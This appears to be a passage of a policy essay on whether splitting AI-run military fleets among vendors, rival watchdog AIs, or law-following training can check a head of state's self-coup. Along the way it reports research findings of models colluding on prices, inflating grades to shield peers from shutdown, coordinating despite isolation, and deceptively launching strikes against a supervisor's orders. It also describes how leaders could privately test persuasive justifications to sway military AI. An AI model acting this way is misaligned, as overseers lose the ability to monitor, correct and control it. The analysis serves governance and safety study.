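| Three vendors, a coup needs two, half of each vendor's risk is shared | 2.7% | 7.6% |

As long as a coup needs most of the fleets, adding vendors lowers the total towards 5 per cent but never below it, because the tasking authority can act alone however many vendors there are.

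The assumption that a coup needs two fleets matters a great deal. Davidson's remark about 10 per cent of the forces suggests that one fleet might be enough if the others stay idle. In that case each new vendor is another way for a coup to succeed, and three vendors carry almost twice the risk of one. A country gets the benefit of the second row only if someone will order the other two fleets to resist and those fleets are able to do so.

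The example is also too pessimistic because it treats any two subverted vendors as partners. Two chief executives who had each planned to rule the country would have to agree on which of them would rule before they could work together.

The other large assumption is that the vendors are subverted independently. Suppose that half of each vendor's 5 per cent comes from a shared cause, such as an AI model that all three use, which subverts either all of them or none. The total risk with three vendors is then about 7.6 per cent, and even a very large number of vendors would lower it only to about 7.4 per cent. If the whole 5 per cent is shared, the total returns to 9.75 per cent, as if there were one vendor. These figures illustrate Forethought's warning about a single AI project.

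A country can get the risk below 5 per cent only by changing who gives the orders. It could divide command among three people, so that a seizure of power needed two of them. If each had a 5 per cent chance of turning, the total risk with three independent vendors would be about 1.4 per cent. But the commanders would have to be as independent of each other as the vendors are, which is unlikely if one president appoints them all and can dismiss them.

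## Whether AI systems can be made rivals of each other

Independent commanders for two fleets are hard to find when one president appoints everybody. An engineer might try building the rivalry into the machines instead. According to premise 2, an AI force has no reason of its own to resist a seizure of power, but developers choose what their systems learn to pursue. They could perhaps train each fleet to pursue rewards for exposing misconduct by the other. The fleets would then watch each other, as an army and a palace guard do, even though both took orders from one office.

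*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposes something close to this. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in a particular setting. A developer might argue, for example, that its AI systems will not seize control because they keep each other in check. Clymer and colleagues call this "coup-proofing", but they designed it to prevent a coup by AI systems against the humans who deploy them, not a self-coup.

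### How the watchdogs would work

In one example, some AI systems are workers that do ordinary jobs, and others are watchdogs that monitor the workers and each other. A watchdog receives a reward if it convincingly shows human evaluators that another system attempted something unacceptable, and a penalty if its report is invalid or unjustified.

The scheme relies on deterrence. Clymer and colleagues model an AI system as if it maximised expected utility, which means weighing how much each outcome is worth to it by how likely the outcome is. Such a system behaves well if

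U(default) > U(unacceptable) × (1 − P(caught)) + U(caught) × P(caught).

The left side is what the system gets by doing its job. The right side is what it can expect from misbehaving, given that it may succeed or be caught. Watchdogs help by raising P(caught).

Elsewhere in the paper, Clymer and colleagues describe a system that cares only about a number between 0 and 1. Its developers set the number to 0.9 by default and to 0 if they catch the system misbehaving. The expected value of misbehaving is then at most 1 − P(caught), so a chance of detection above 10 per cent is enough to deter it.

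The watchdog also has to prefer reporting to silence, which is harder to arrange. To extend the example, suppose a watchdog gets 1 for a report the evaluators accept, 0 for one they reject, and 0.9 for saying nothing. If they accept a true report with probability v, reporting is worth v, so the watchdog stays silent unless v is above 0.9. The developers could lower that default to 0.5, so that reporting is worthwhile whenever v is above 0.5. But the watchdog would then have less to lose by misbehaving itself, and deterring it would take a 50 per cent chance of detection. A milder penalty for rejected reports would encourage both true reports and false accusations.

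Clymer and colleagues recognise that human evaluators must be able to verify the accusations reliably. They also worry that watchdogs and workers might cooperate to get higher rewards. To make this less likely, they suggest training the systems so that their goals are probably uncorrelated, and arranging the work so that many systems would have to coordinate to do serious harm.

Uncorrelated goals are a weaker check on AI systems than opposed goals. If system A's goal is to get fuel and system B's is to get spare parts, neither loses when the other succeeds, so they can easily agree to share a captured depot. A deal that benefits both would be impossible only if every gain for one were a loss for the other.

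### Modelling incentives and predicting coordination

The scheme works only if developers can model the systems' incentives and predict whether the systems will coordinate. Clymer and colleagues rate coup-proofing as highly practical but only moderately strong, mainly because assumptions about an AI system's motives are hard to justify. They also think strongly superhuman systems might escape the incentives entirely.

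Later evidence on the first condition is mixed. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes. The largest models showed circular preferences, such as preferring X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, less than 1 per cent of the time. A single utility function also fit larger models' choices better, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to set the right reward.

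*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the exercise with seven newer models, asking about religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94 per cent of the choices held out of the fitting. But the paper's subtitle refers to a "utility-behavior gap", and such a gap would be a serious problem for coup-proofing, because a watchdog has to act on its reward, and a model that consistently states a preference may not work to satisfy it.

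*Incoherent Values?* (2026) raises a different doubt, about whether the preferences extend to new cases. It systematically varies the statements that models choose between and finds current models less coherent than earlier work suggested. This matters for a watchdog because developers can only rehearse a seizure of power in training, so a real one would be a new case.

The closest evidence on coordination concerns models that protect each other. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, by Potter and colleagues (2026), tested eight leading models from several developers. All of them sometimes tried to save another model from shutdown, against their users' wishes and without being instructed to. Some of the tasks were uncomfortably similar to a watchdog's job. A model had to grade another model's work and had information that a low grade would lead to the other model's shutdown, and the researchers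 checked whether it inflated the grade.

*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication, confirmed the direction of the effect in five of the models, although its size sometimes differed considerably. It also tested four models with a human employee facing dismissal in place of the AI peer. They protected the human about as much, so the behaviour does not appear to be a special loyalty among AI systems, but it would still make them poor at monitoring each other. Neither set of experiments tested rewarding models for proven reports, and a suitable reward might overcome the leniency.

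METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of one developer's agents had communicated and acted together, even though the developer had meant to isolate them from each other.

### Two systems and one head of state

Suppose both conditions hold anyway. Two vendors' systems, A and B, each run half the security robots in a capital, and each earns a reward for every proven report against the other. The head of state orders both to detain the legislature.

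The head of state's office gives System A and System B each half of an order. System A carries out its half by sending its robots to the parliament. System B has excellent evidence of this and can report it, but the report goes to the same office, which rejects it. This makes v zero in the earlier arithmetic, so a system that predicts the rejection sends no report.

The office can also decide what counts as misconduct. Suppose it counts disobeying the head of state as misconduct, and the head of state orders system A's robots to detain the legislature. System B is then rewarded for reporting that the robots are not complying, so system A does better by obeying, and the rivalry helps the head of state carry out the detention.

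Suppose instead that both systems send their reports to an inspector whom the head of state cannot dismiss. This could work, but the inspector must receive the reports through a channel that the head of state cannot block. The inspector must also control the rewards, or the head of state can offer a higher one for silence. The inspector also needs some way to stop the robots, such as revoking credentials they need to run. Someone with these powers is an independent principal, and a rival one if they would also lose from the self-coup, so the design still needs the second human it was supposed to replace.

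Designers could try to do without an inspector by fixing the rewards in advance and having the systems broadcast every report to the public. A public alarm might be quite valuable. Davidson worries that self-coups may have no clear moment of change, and a broadcast could give officials and citizens one. But someone would still have to respond, and the head of state might have switched off the broadcasts months earlier. Forethought acknowledges a real risk that a powerful leader could remove many of its recommended safeguards on the way to seizing power. A system that refused an order to help seize power would not depend on anyone reading a report, but developers could train a single system to refuse, without any rival.

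Premise 2 therefore needs a correction. Clymer and colleagues define preferences by behaviour, and in that sense a watchdog can have a reason to resist. But people create that reason through training and rewards, and whoever controls those can usually remove it. Built-in rivalry can check the AI systems and any vendor whose product the other vendor's watchdog catches. It checks the tasking authority only if somebody else receives the watchdog's reports and can act on them.

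### Different makers, errors, aims and commanders

When people say that two AI forces are "different", they may mean any of four things.

| What differs | Example | What it helps with |
|---|---|---|
| Makers | Two companies build fleets A and B | A secret loyalty planted at one company reaches only that company's fleet |
| Errors | Fog confuses fleet A's software and darkness confuses fleet B's | One flaw is less likely to disable both fleets |
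| Aims | Each fleet's AI earns rewards for exposing the other | One fleet's AI may report the other's misconduct |
| Commanders | The president commands fleet A and someone else commands fleet B | The other commander can refuse to join a self-coup |

A government can see from its contracts whether its AI systems come from different makers. But tests of language models give little support for the assumption that systems from different makers will make different errors.

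*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from the Helm leaderboard. Two good models often agree because both are right, so the study measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. They did so 60 per cent of the time. If they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers to each question, they would have matched a third of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figure was 42 per cent, against about 13 per cent by chance. Errors were also correlated when 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions.

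Models from the same company made somewhat more similar errors. But more accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. In one case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two. A military that bought both as a precaution would get nearly the same mistakes from each.

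Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar result with a different measure. Two independent models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82 per cent of questions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so raw agreement exaggerates their similarity. Goel and colleagues correct for this with

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

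A value of 0 means that two models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would. The full measure also accounts for which wrong answer each model favours and the probability it gives each option. The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy, compared each model with those in its group from other developers, and found that similarity rose with accuracy.

They also had nine models judge whether other models' answers were correct. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A watchdog may likewise overlook a worker's mistake because it would have made the same one.

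The pattern has persisted in newer models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. Each model was right at least 91 per cent of the time on the main dataset, but their errors had an average correlation ρ of 0.56. This made the three models equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges, using the formula n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of models. When the researchers added three Gemini models, the average correlation was 0.42 for pairs of leading models from different companies and 0.40 for pairs of Gemini models.

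The correlation between a leading model and a much smaller open-weight model was only 0.07. A buyer who wanted different errors might therefore gain more by adding a weaker kind of model than a second leading company's model, though with some loss of accuracy. Hossain and colleagues could not identify why the leading models fail together.

Human judgement seems to be more varied than that of AI systems, at least in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range among human forecasters.

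These studies weaken the assumption that a second company's systems will have different blind spots, but none of them tested weapons or looked for secret loyalties. A correlation between wrong exam answers also does not measure the probability that one attacker can subvert two fleets, so it cannot replace the invented figure for shared risk in the earlier vendor example.

Even uncorrelated errors would not give the fleets opposed interests. Suppose fog sometimes makes fleet A miss its targets and darkness does the same to fleet B. If the president orders both to surround the parliament, neither fleet errs by obeying, because both are doing what their designers intended. Their different weaknesses may help the president. If either fleet could do the job alone and each had an independent 10 per cent chance of failing, both would fail only 1 per cent of the time.

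AI systems can also have opposed aims while making the same errors. When a chess program plays against a copy of itself, both sides have the same maker and the same blind spots, but each move that helps White hurts Black. The programmer who set up the game can still stop it or tell both copies to play for a draw.

### Rival commanders with cooperative machines

Conversely, two people might be real rivals while their AI systems cooperate. Suppose fleet B's commander has strong reasons to resist the president, but fleet B's AI colludes with fleet A's and keeps fleet B's aircraft on the ground.

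Economics experiments provide some evidence that AI systems can cooperate across such a divide. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had language models set prices for competing firms in simulated markets. The models quickly reached prices and profits above the competitive level. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), models chose how much of several goods their firms should produce, and they divided up the market.

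These models' cooperation raised their firms' profits at the buyers' expense. The models did not betray their firms, so the military parallel is limited. Still, Fish and colleagues found that concern about a price war helped keep prices high. An AI force told to preserve its aircraft might hold back from a fight for a similar reason, much as Niger's army said it wanted to avoid bloodshed between the forces. Fish and colleagues also found that small changes in the wording of the instructions substantially affected prices, so a commander might not know in advance how the fleet would behave.

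Buying AI systems from different vendors might help make them rivals. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) notes that studies of collusion typically use identical or nearly identical agents, and examines whether collusion survives when firms use different models, prompts and information. If collusion often breaks down under those conditions, rival commanders would have good reason to avoid buying the same AI.

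Rival principals are therefore not enough to create a balance. This is consistent with premise 1, because a commander whose fleet makes its own arrangements with the other side can no longer resist. Such a commander would be better off with simple drones that carry out any authenticated order.

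## AI systems that refuse unlawful orders

Drones that carry out any authenticated order would be as useful to the president as to a commander who wants to resist the president. Designers could instead train the drones to check each order against the law and refuse unlawful ones, whoever gives them. If that worked, premise 2 would be false. If a president ordered fleets A and B to close the legislature, both would refuse, even though nobody else commanded either of them.

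This is less far-fetched than it may sound, because human soldiers have recently done something similar.

### South Korea in December 2024

President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law at 22:27 on 3 December 2024 and sent troops to the National Assembly, which had the power to lift it. Yoon was the only commander-in-chief, so the officers who obstructed him were not following a rival one.

*The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025) names several of them. Colonel Kim Moon-sang had to approve flights through Seoul's airspace. He refused to let in the helicopters carrying the troops at 22:46, and twice more after that, because nobody would tell him clearly what the flight was for. The helicopters reached the Assembly at 23:40, about 40 minutes late. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun had orders to bring the lawmakers out of the building, but told his troops to wait on the far side of a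 bridge. Lieutenant Colonel Ryu Ga-young, the legal director of the Army's 1st Corps, reported that its orders were illegal, and the corps sent no troops, although others did. The Diplomat's *The Martial Law Crisis* (2025) adds that a commander in the 1st Airborne Brigade kept the live ammunition himself and told his soldiers to avoid contact with civilians.

At 01:02, the Assembly voted to lift martial law. According to News Ghana's *South Korea Jails Former President for Life Over Martial Law*, 190 of the 300 lawmakers voted, all in favor, and Yoon rescinded the decree about six hours after announcing it. Won credits the helicopters' delay with giving enough lawmakers time to arrive. But the helicopters arrived 82 minutes before the vote, so the soldiers had more than an hour to clear the building. Their restraint there probably mattered at least as much as the delay.

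Many people obeyed, at least in part. The national police chief sent officers to the Assembly but did not cooperate with an order to arrest lawmakers. AP's *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* reports that lawmakers had to break through a blockade of heavily armed soldiers and police to vote, and that presidential security forces resisted Yoon's arrest weeks later. The officers also had good reason to stress their reluctance afterwards. According to Asia Business Daily, a court held in February 2026 that field commanders were liable if they at least implicitly recognised the orders as insurrection and still carried out core tasks.

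Some of the refusal was procedural. Colonel Kim asked what the flight was for, got no clear answer, and could refuse on that basis without concluding that a self-coup was under way. Software could easily apply the same rule, but a president who knew about the rule could prepare a false answer.

The officers' reluctance also gave the Assembly the few hours it needed to end martial law by a vote. Without a body that had this power, the officers would have had to keep refusing day after day while Yoon looked for replacements. South Korea is therefore good evidence that refusal can check a sole commander-in-chief, but much weaker evidence that refusal is enough without another independent body.

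### The case for training AI systems to refuse

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, propose that AI agents in government should be loyal to their principals only within the law. Such an agent would refuse illegal orders and would not use illegal means to carry out legal ones. The paper calls agents without this limit "AI henchmen". Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, a critical evaluation of the proposal, says its central innovation is to give AI agents legal duties without making them legal persons with full rights.

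In an example from O'Keefe and colleagues, set in 2032, a president who is losing an election campaign uses an AI adviser to secretly order a team of military AI agents to kill her opponent. The agents find out that he will cross a bridge in a self-driving bus. They hack the bus, steer it off the bridge, and make the attack look like the work of foreign hackers. A human soldier would have had a duty to disobey this order, but no human soldier receives it.

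One argument for designing AI agents to refuse unlawful orders is that the threat of punishment can't deter them as it deters people. An officer who obeys an unlawful order may go to prison. The Korea Herald's *Yoon Suk Yeol's sentence rises to 7 years in prison on appeal* describes a ruling that South Korean officials are not required to follow unlawful instructions, and Yoon's former defence minister received 30 years for his part in the martial law plan. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that an AI henchman's main reason to obey the law would be to keep its principal out of trouble. That reason would not apply if the principal expected to control the courts within days.

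O'Keefe and several of the same colleagues later held a workshop on the proposal. Participants disagreed about how well liability would restrain private companies that use AI agents, but few disputed that liability would deter government AI agents less than it deters government employees (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026, *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*).

Forethought also recommends that AI systems follow the law, which it says helps against every route to a coup. It adds that military systems would sometimes have to refuse an order even when a military leader insists it is legal. It would separately prohibit some acts that could enable a coup without being illegal, such as planting a secret loyalty.

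Trained refusal could improve on human refusal, which depends on an officer like Colonel Kim happening to be on duty when an unlawful order comes. If training worked perfectly, every drone in the fleet would be as cautious as he was, and inspectors could test for that caution in advance.

### What tests have measured

The evidence that models would refuse unlawful orders is weaker than the argument for training them to refuse. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* summarises two sets of simulated crises. In the first, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five language models play military or foreign-policy decision-makers for different countries, while another model generated the consequences of their decisions. All five models tended to escalate early on. Most occasionally took violent or nuclear action, although peaceful actions were more common.

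In the second, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested twelve models, including Claude 3.5, GPT-4o and o1. The models used deception and behaved catastrophically without being told to, and launched nuclear strikes in defiance of a supervisor's commands. Better reasoning did not reduce the risk.

Neither experiment measured how often models refuse unlawful orders from an authorised commander, so neither fits the question closely. The models are also old by the standards of late 2026. Xu and colleagues' result is still a useful warning that a model can disobey by using force its supervisor has forbidden.

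A closer test would pair lawful and unlawful orders from the same authenticated commander, such as an order to clear the parliament because of a bomb threat and an order to clear it before a vote. Researchers would have to count refusals of both, because if they counted only refusals of the unlawful order, a system that refused everything would get a perfect score.

The main obstacle to AI systems refusing unlawful orders is probably a lack of facts rather than ignorance of the law. The workshop report notes that GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B in law school exams in 2022, whereas o3 earned several A+ grades in the spring of 2025. But exam questions supply the facts, and someone given an order may have to ask for them, as Colonel Kim did at 22:46 without getting them.

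An order can also look lawful because its unlawful purpose is hidden. In December 2026 an appeals court sentenced Yoon to 23 years in prison in a case about drones sent covertly into Pyongyang around October 2024. According to Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026), the charge was that he wanted to provoke North Korea to create a pretext for martial law. A crew told to fly a drone over an enemy capital, or an AI system that saw only the flight order, could easily take this for an ordinary, if risky, military operation.

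### Two presidents and two courts

A disputed election is harder still. Suppose one court rules that the vote in a decisive region was void, so the incumbent president stays in office until a new vote, while another court rules that the challenger won. On the day the new term begins, the president and the challenger each order the drones to secure the parliament and keep the other side out. Both orders carry valid credentials, because the outgoing and incoming staff each have a set.

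A drone trained to refuse unlawful orders cannot tell which order to refuse until it has determined who is president. O'Keefe and colleagues consider two ways a law-following system might settle such a question. It could rely on its own reading of the law, but it might reach radically unorthodox conclusions, and acting on them could threaten the stability of the legal order. Or it could predict how a court would rule. That ties its decision to an existing human authority, but in this case two courts have already ruled differently, and the highest court may not have ruled yet.

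Another problem with predicting court rulings is that many legal rules binding the executive are unlikely ever to come before a court. O'Keefe and colleagues also point out that the system must not count bribed judges, hidden evidence or a presidential pardon as reasons to expect a favourable ruling. This restriction matters a great deal in a self-coup, because an accurate forecast might be that frightened judges will approve whatever the winner did.

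South Korea's courts took much longer to rule on Yoon's declaration of martial law than a drone would have to decide whether to obey it. The Korea Times (2025) reports that the Constitutional Court rejected one of his grounds, alleged election fraud. That ruling came four months after the troops went in. The criminal court that convicted Yoon of insurrection ruled 443 days after the declaration, according to Dong-Ilbo's *Former President Yoon gets life for insurrection* (2026). The criminal court held that martial law can amount to insurrection even if it appears to be an exercise of constitutional authority. Checking that the right official had signed the decree would therefore not have been enough to establish that it was lawful.

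The drones could refuse both claimants, but that would not be neutral. Idle drones would help whoever already holds the parliament to keep it, whether that is the incumbent's bodyguards or a crowd of the challenger's supporters.

Drones with the same training may well all respond to an order in the same way. Suppose that each of 1,000 soldiers has a 5 per cent chance of refusing an order, independently of the others. About 50 will refuse, and it is almost certain that at least one will. Now suppose that 1,000 drones run the same model and receive the same order, which the model has a 5 per cent chance of classifying as unlawful. There is then a 95 per cent chance that every drone obeys and a 5 per cent chance that every drone refuses. The average rate of refusal is the same, but the drone army no longer has a few members who refuse when the rest obey.

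Real drones would behave somewhat less uniformly, because their inputs would differ and a model's outputs can vary from one run to the next. Soldiers, for their part, do not decide independently, since they watch each other. The difference in uniformity between drones and soldiers is still likely to be large.

Buying from two vendors might break up this uniformity, though Kim and colleagues' work on shared errors suggests that it might not. If it did, fleet A might accept the incumbent's court ruling and fleet B the challenger's. The two armed forces would then have rival human principals. This would resemble counterbalancing, but the division would depend on small differences in how two companies had trained their models, and nobody would have chosen it. Two fleets that each classified the other's orders as unlawful could start a civil war.

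In a plain self-coup, splitting the AI forces into several fleets can help the president, just as extra vendors raised the risk in the earlier example when one subverted fleet was enough. Suppose each fleet independently has a 90 per cent chance of refusing to close the legislature. A president who needs only one willing fleet has a 10 per cent chance of success with one fleet and about 27 per cent with three. If the president needed all three fleets, the chance would be 0.1 per cent. So diversity among systems that merely refuse protects against a self-coup only when the president needs all of them.

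### Who settles the unclear cases

Somebody has to decide how the systems will treat cases like the disputed election, and that person gains power over the result.

The *model specification*, the document that describes how an AI system should behave and guides its training, could settle the question years in advance, for example by requiring the drones to obey whichever candidate the electoral commission certifies. This rule is clear, and everyone could read it before the election. But it would also make the commission worth capturing, since whoever controlled the certificate would control the fleets. Yoon sent soldiers to South Korea's National Election Commission as well as to the Assembly.

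Even a detailed specification leaves choices open. In their workshop report, O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether a law-following system should follow a law's text or its purpose, and how strictly it should obey. The people who write a specification may answer these questions without noticing the political consequences. For example, an engineer who tells the drones to prefer the plain text might decide an election ten years later.

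A committee could consider the facts of each case as it arose, but its decisions would affect every system at once. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that a single district judge with an unusual legal philosophy could change the behaviour of all law-following AI systems. They suggest that a panel of judges, chosen at random from around the country, should hear such disputes first. Random selection would make it harder to know in advance whom to bribe or threaten. The panel would still need a communication link to the drones that the president could not cut, and it is also unclear whether courts can hold out against a president.

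If the model decides for itself whether an order is lawful, power goes to the people who trained it and to those who control what it sees. Forethought warns that military leaders could use AI to help them write justifications that persuade military systems to support a coup. They could test these in private on a copy of the model, whereas a human officer might report the first attempt. If each new wording had a 1 in 1,000 chance of working, independently of the rest, 1,000 attempts would give about a 63 per cent chance of at least one success.

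In the United States, the president also has a claim to decide whether an order is lawful, because the president can issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch. Presidents usually delegate this task to lawyers in the Justice Department. If AI systems had to accept these interpretations, the president could make almost any order acceptable by first declaring it lawful. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether a law requiring the systems to reject some of these interpretations would intrude too far on the president's authority.

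### Refusing and resisting

Unlike a palace guard, which can fight the plotters, a system that refuses an order only withholds its own help, and the president can look for help elsewhere. When South Korea's 1st Corps stayed away, other corps still sent troops. Similarly, if fleet B refuses to surround the parliament but fleet A agrees, fleet A can still carry out the order.

Refusal is therefore most effective when the president depends on whoever refuses. A president who has replaced almost the whole army with one fleet is very vulnerable if that fleet refuses an order. The same president would be much less vulnerable with a second fleet, a loyal police force and a few hundred armed supporters.

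Designers could try to close this gap by having fleet B attack fleet A when fleet B detects a self-coup. Fleet B would then be much closer to a real counterweight, even if the president had dismissed every general who might object.

False alarms are less dangerous if they lead an AI force to refuse orders than if they lead it to attack. Suppose that fleet B's software reviews 100,000 orders a year, one of which is part of a self-coup, and that it has a 99 per cent chance of flagging that order but wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the others. It would raise about 100 false alarms for every true one. If fleet B refuses the orders it flags, about 100 lawful orders a year would wait while someone checks them. That delay could lead to deaths in a war but would usually be tolerable in peacetime. If fleet B attacks whenever it flags an order, it would start about 100 battles a year with the country's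 own forces over lawful orders.

If a foreign intelligence service could forge convincing evidence of a self-coup, it might deliberately set off a false alarm and get fleet B to attack a lawful government. In the disputed election, fleet B might attack the rightful winner because it misread a court ruling. A force allowed to fight its commander on its own interpretation of the law also has no human principal when it opens fire. If its training has gone wrong, nothing in its orders will stop it. These reasons seem decisive against such a design, at least until people can verify a model's legal judgement far better than they can now.

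AI systems can take useful steps between refusing and fighting. Forethought proposes that they should alert independent people when someone asks for help with a coup. An alert could expose a plot that was still secret, though South Korea's lawmakers would have learned little from one, because Yoon had announced martial law on television.

Colonel Kim didn't fire on the helicopters, but he delayed soldiers he did not command by refusing them permission to fly over Seoul. An AI system that managed airspace, fuel or communications could obstruct a self-coup in the same way. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that government AI agents should refuse to work with any agent that is not verifiably law-following. Under that rule, Fleet A might accept an order to surround the parliament but be unable to get fuel.

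This is probably the best a machine can safely do without a human decision. But it helps only if fleet A depends on the other system, and a president who foresaw the problem could remove that dependence by giving fleet A its own fuel depot.

### Who can retrain the system

If both fleets refuse and the legislature survives, the president still has the authority to assign the fleets' tasks and can order engineers to remove their tendency to refuse.

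Training a model to stop refusing unlawful orders may not be difficult. Forethought notes that any fine-tuning, meaning further training of a finished model, could produce a model that acts against its original specification, and that technical staff fine-tune models all the time. A compliant version may already exist, since developers' employees often work with "helpful-only" models that have few safeguards. If one vendor's model can't be retrained, a president whose command software accepts several vendors' models can switch to another.

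A trained refusal would very likely defeat an attempt as brief as Yoon's martial law, which lasted about six hours, if retraining and reinstalling a fleet's software takes two weeks. In that time lawmakers could meet, courts could sit and officials could resign. A patient president, however, would retrain the software before the attempt. The Pyongyang drone case suggests that Yoon was preparing about two months before he declared martial law, which would have been long enough to retrain and reinstall the software. Such a president might also present the change as routine, perhaps as a correction to software that had refused too many lawful orders. If false alarms were as common as in the earlier arithmetic, that explanation would be accurate.

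Several measures could make retraining harder. Forethought suggests taking a digital fingerprint of a model right after training and keeping copies of it in several safe places. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the model's *weights* (the numbers that determine its behaviour), so any change to the weights changes the code. Different teams could control different stages of development, so that no office could alter a model alone. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest chips that run an AI agent only if a private or government body has certified it as law-following. Congress could then require the government to use only such chips.

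Each of these measures relies on someone the president does not control. Detecting a changed fingerprint helps only if the person who checks it can ground the fleet or at least raise the alarm. The teams must be able to say no without losing their jobs. If the president can replace the head of the certifying body, the new head can certify a fleet that obeys the president. A vendor that could enforce limits on how its model was used might also serve as an independent check.

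Anyone who can protect the refusal in this way is an independent principal, even if they can't command the drones. Their power is narrower than a palace guard commander's, because they can keep the drones from joining a self-coup but can't use them to launch their own coup. After the coup in Niger, a country might reasonably prefer such a person to a second commander.

Engineers might try to do without this person by fixing a system's weights in hardware so that nobody can retrain it. This is the hardest case for premise 2. If the system worked, it would refuse a president's unlawful orders even if no living rival of the president protected it. The only independent power would belong to the people who wrote its specification, and they might have retired years ago.

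If a system's weights could never be changed, its mistakes would be permanent. A system that misread one clause of the constitution would keep misreading it, and it might refuse lawful orders after an amendment unless it could take account of new laws. The military would want some way to correct such errors, and whoever controlled the corrections would control which orders the system refused. If correction were impossible, the president could order a new fleet with different software. Unless someone could block that purchase, the old fleet's refusal would protect the legislature only until the new fleet was ready.

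## Whether an AI vendor can act as an independent check

A president who wants a new fleet needs a company to build it, and the company might refuse. It might also try to restrict what the old fleet does. Premise 3, that buying from different vendors gives no other person control of the force, is true of vendors that deliver an aircraft and leave. But an AI vendor may go on supplying software, running servers and enforcing terms of use for years. If a fleet could not fly without that software or those servers, the vendor's chief executive would have some power over the president.

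In 2026 the US Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) fought Anthropic over two limits on the military's use of Claude. The resulting lawsuits produced unusually detailed evidence of what a vendor can do once the military has its model.

### What a vendor controls after delivery

A vendor can forbid certain uses in its contract, train the model to refuse them, or run monitoring software that detects and blocks them. It can later change the model's behaviour with an update, or withdraw the model. All these methods can work on an ordinary commercial service, where customers send requests to computers that the vendor or its partners run.

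Most of the ways a vendor could check how its model is used stop working on a government's classified network. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes evidence about Claude that the government did not rebut. The department uses a version called Claude Gov, which includes a monitor that scores the risk of prompts. The monitor cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the prompts or the scores. Once the department has deployed a model, Anthropic cannot access it, alter it or shut it down. Anthropic also cannot patch the model like ordinary software. It has to train a complete replacement, which the department and outside cloud companies test before anyone uses it in operations.

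| Lever | On the vendor's own service | On a classified network |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | The vendor can look for breaches and cut off the customer | The vendor can sue, if it learns of a breach |
| Trained restrictions | They work | They work until someone retrains or replaces the model |
| Monitoring | It can block some requests | The vendor sees nothing and can block nothing |
| Updates | The vendor decides when to install them | The vendor can offer or withhold a new model, and the government decides whether to install it |
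| Withdrawal | It takes effect at once | The old model keeps running |

Contract terms remain in force, but the vendor has no technical way to enforce them. Suppose a president's office breaches the contract by using a model on a classified network to plan the arrest of legislators. The vendor might not learn of the plan until the arrests begin, and only then could it sue. Anthropic won a preliminary injunction 17 days after it sued the department, which is quick for a court, but a self-coup could be over by then.

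A model's trained restrictions remain in place wherever it is deployed, and they work without further action by the vendor. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. So a trained restriction can block a government user's request, but a vendor that wants to keep its customer may help to remove the restriction.

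Withholding updates works slowly, and how slowly depends on the task. If an enemy changes its radio jamming every few weeks, a drone with old navigation software may soon be useless. A model that drafts plans for a headquarters could stay useful for a year or more without updates, and a self-coup might need it for only a day.

A military can depend heavily on an AI model without depending on the company that made it, just as soldiers can keep using a rifle after its manufacturer goes bankrupt.

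### The dispute over Claude

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Department of Defense allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Officials seem to have accepted these limits, since they gave the company a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and signed an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025.

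In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, a department platform. The department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two bans. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services, so other vendors would face the same demand.

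Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth called the company's concerns understandable. But he said the department had many other vendors, which had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power". He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it did not, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage or subvert government systems, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits.

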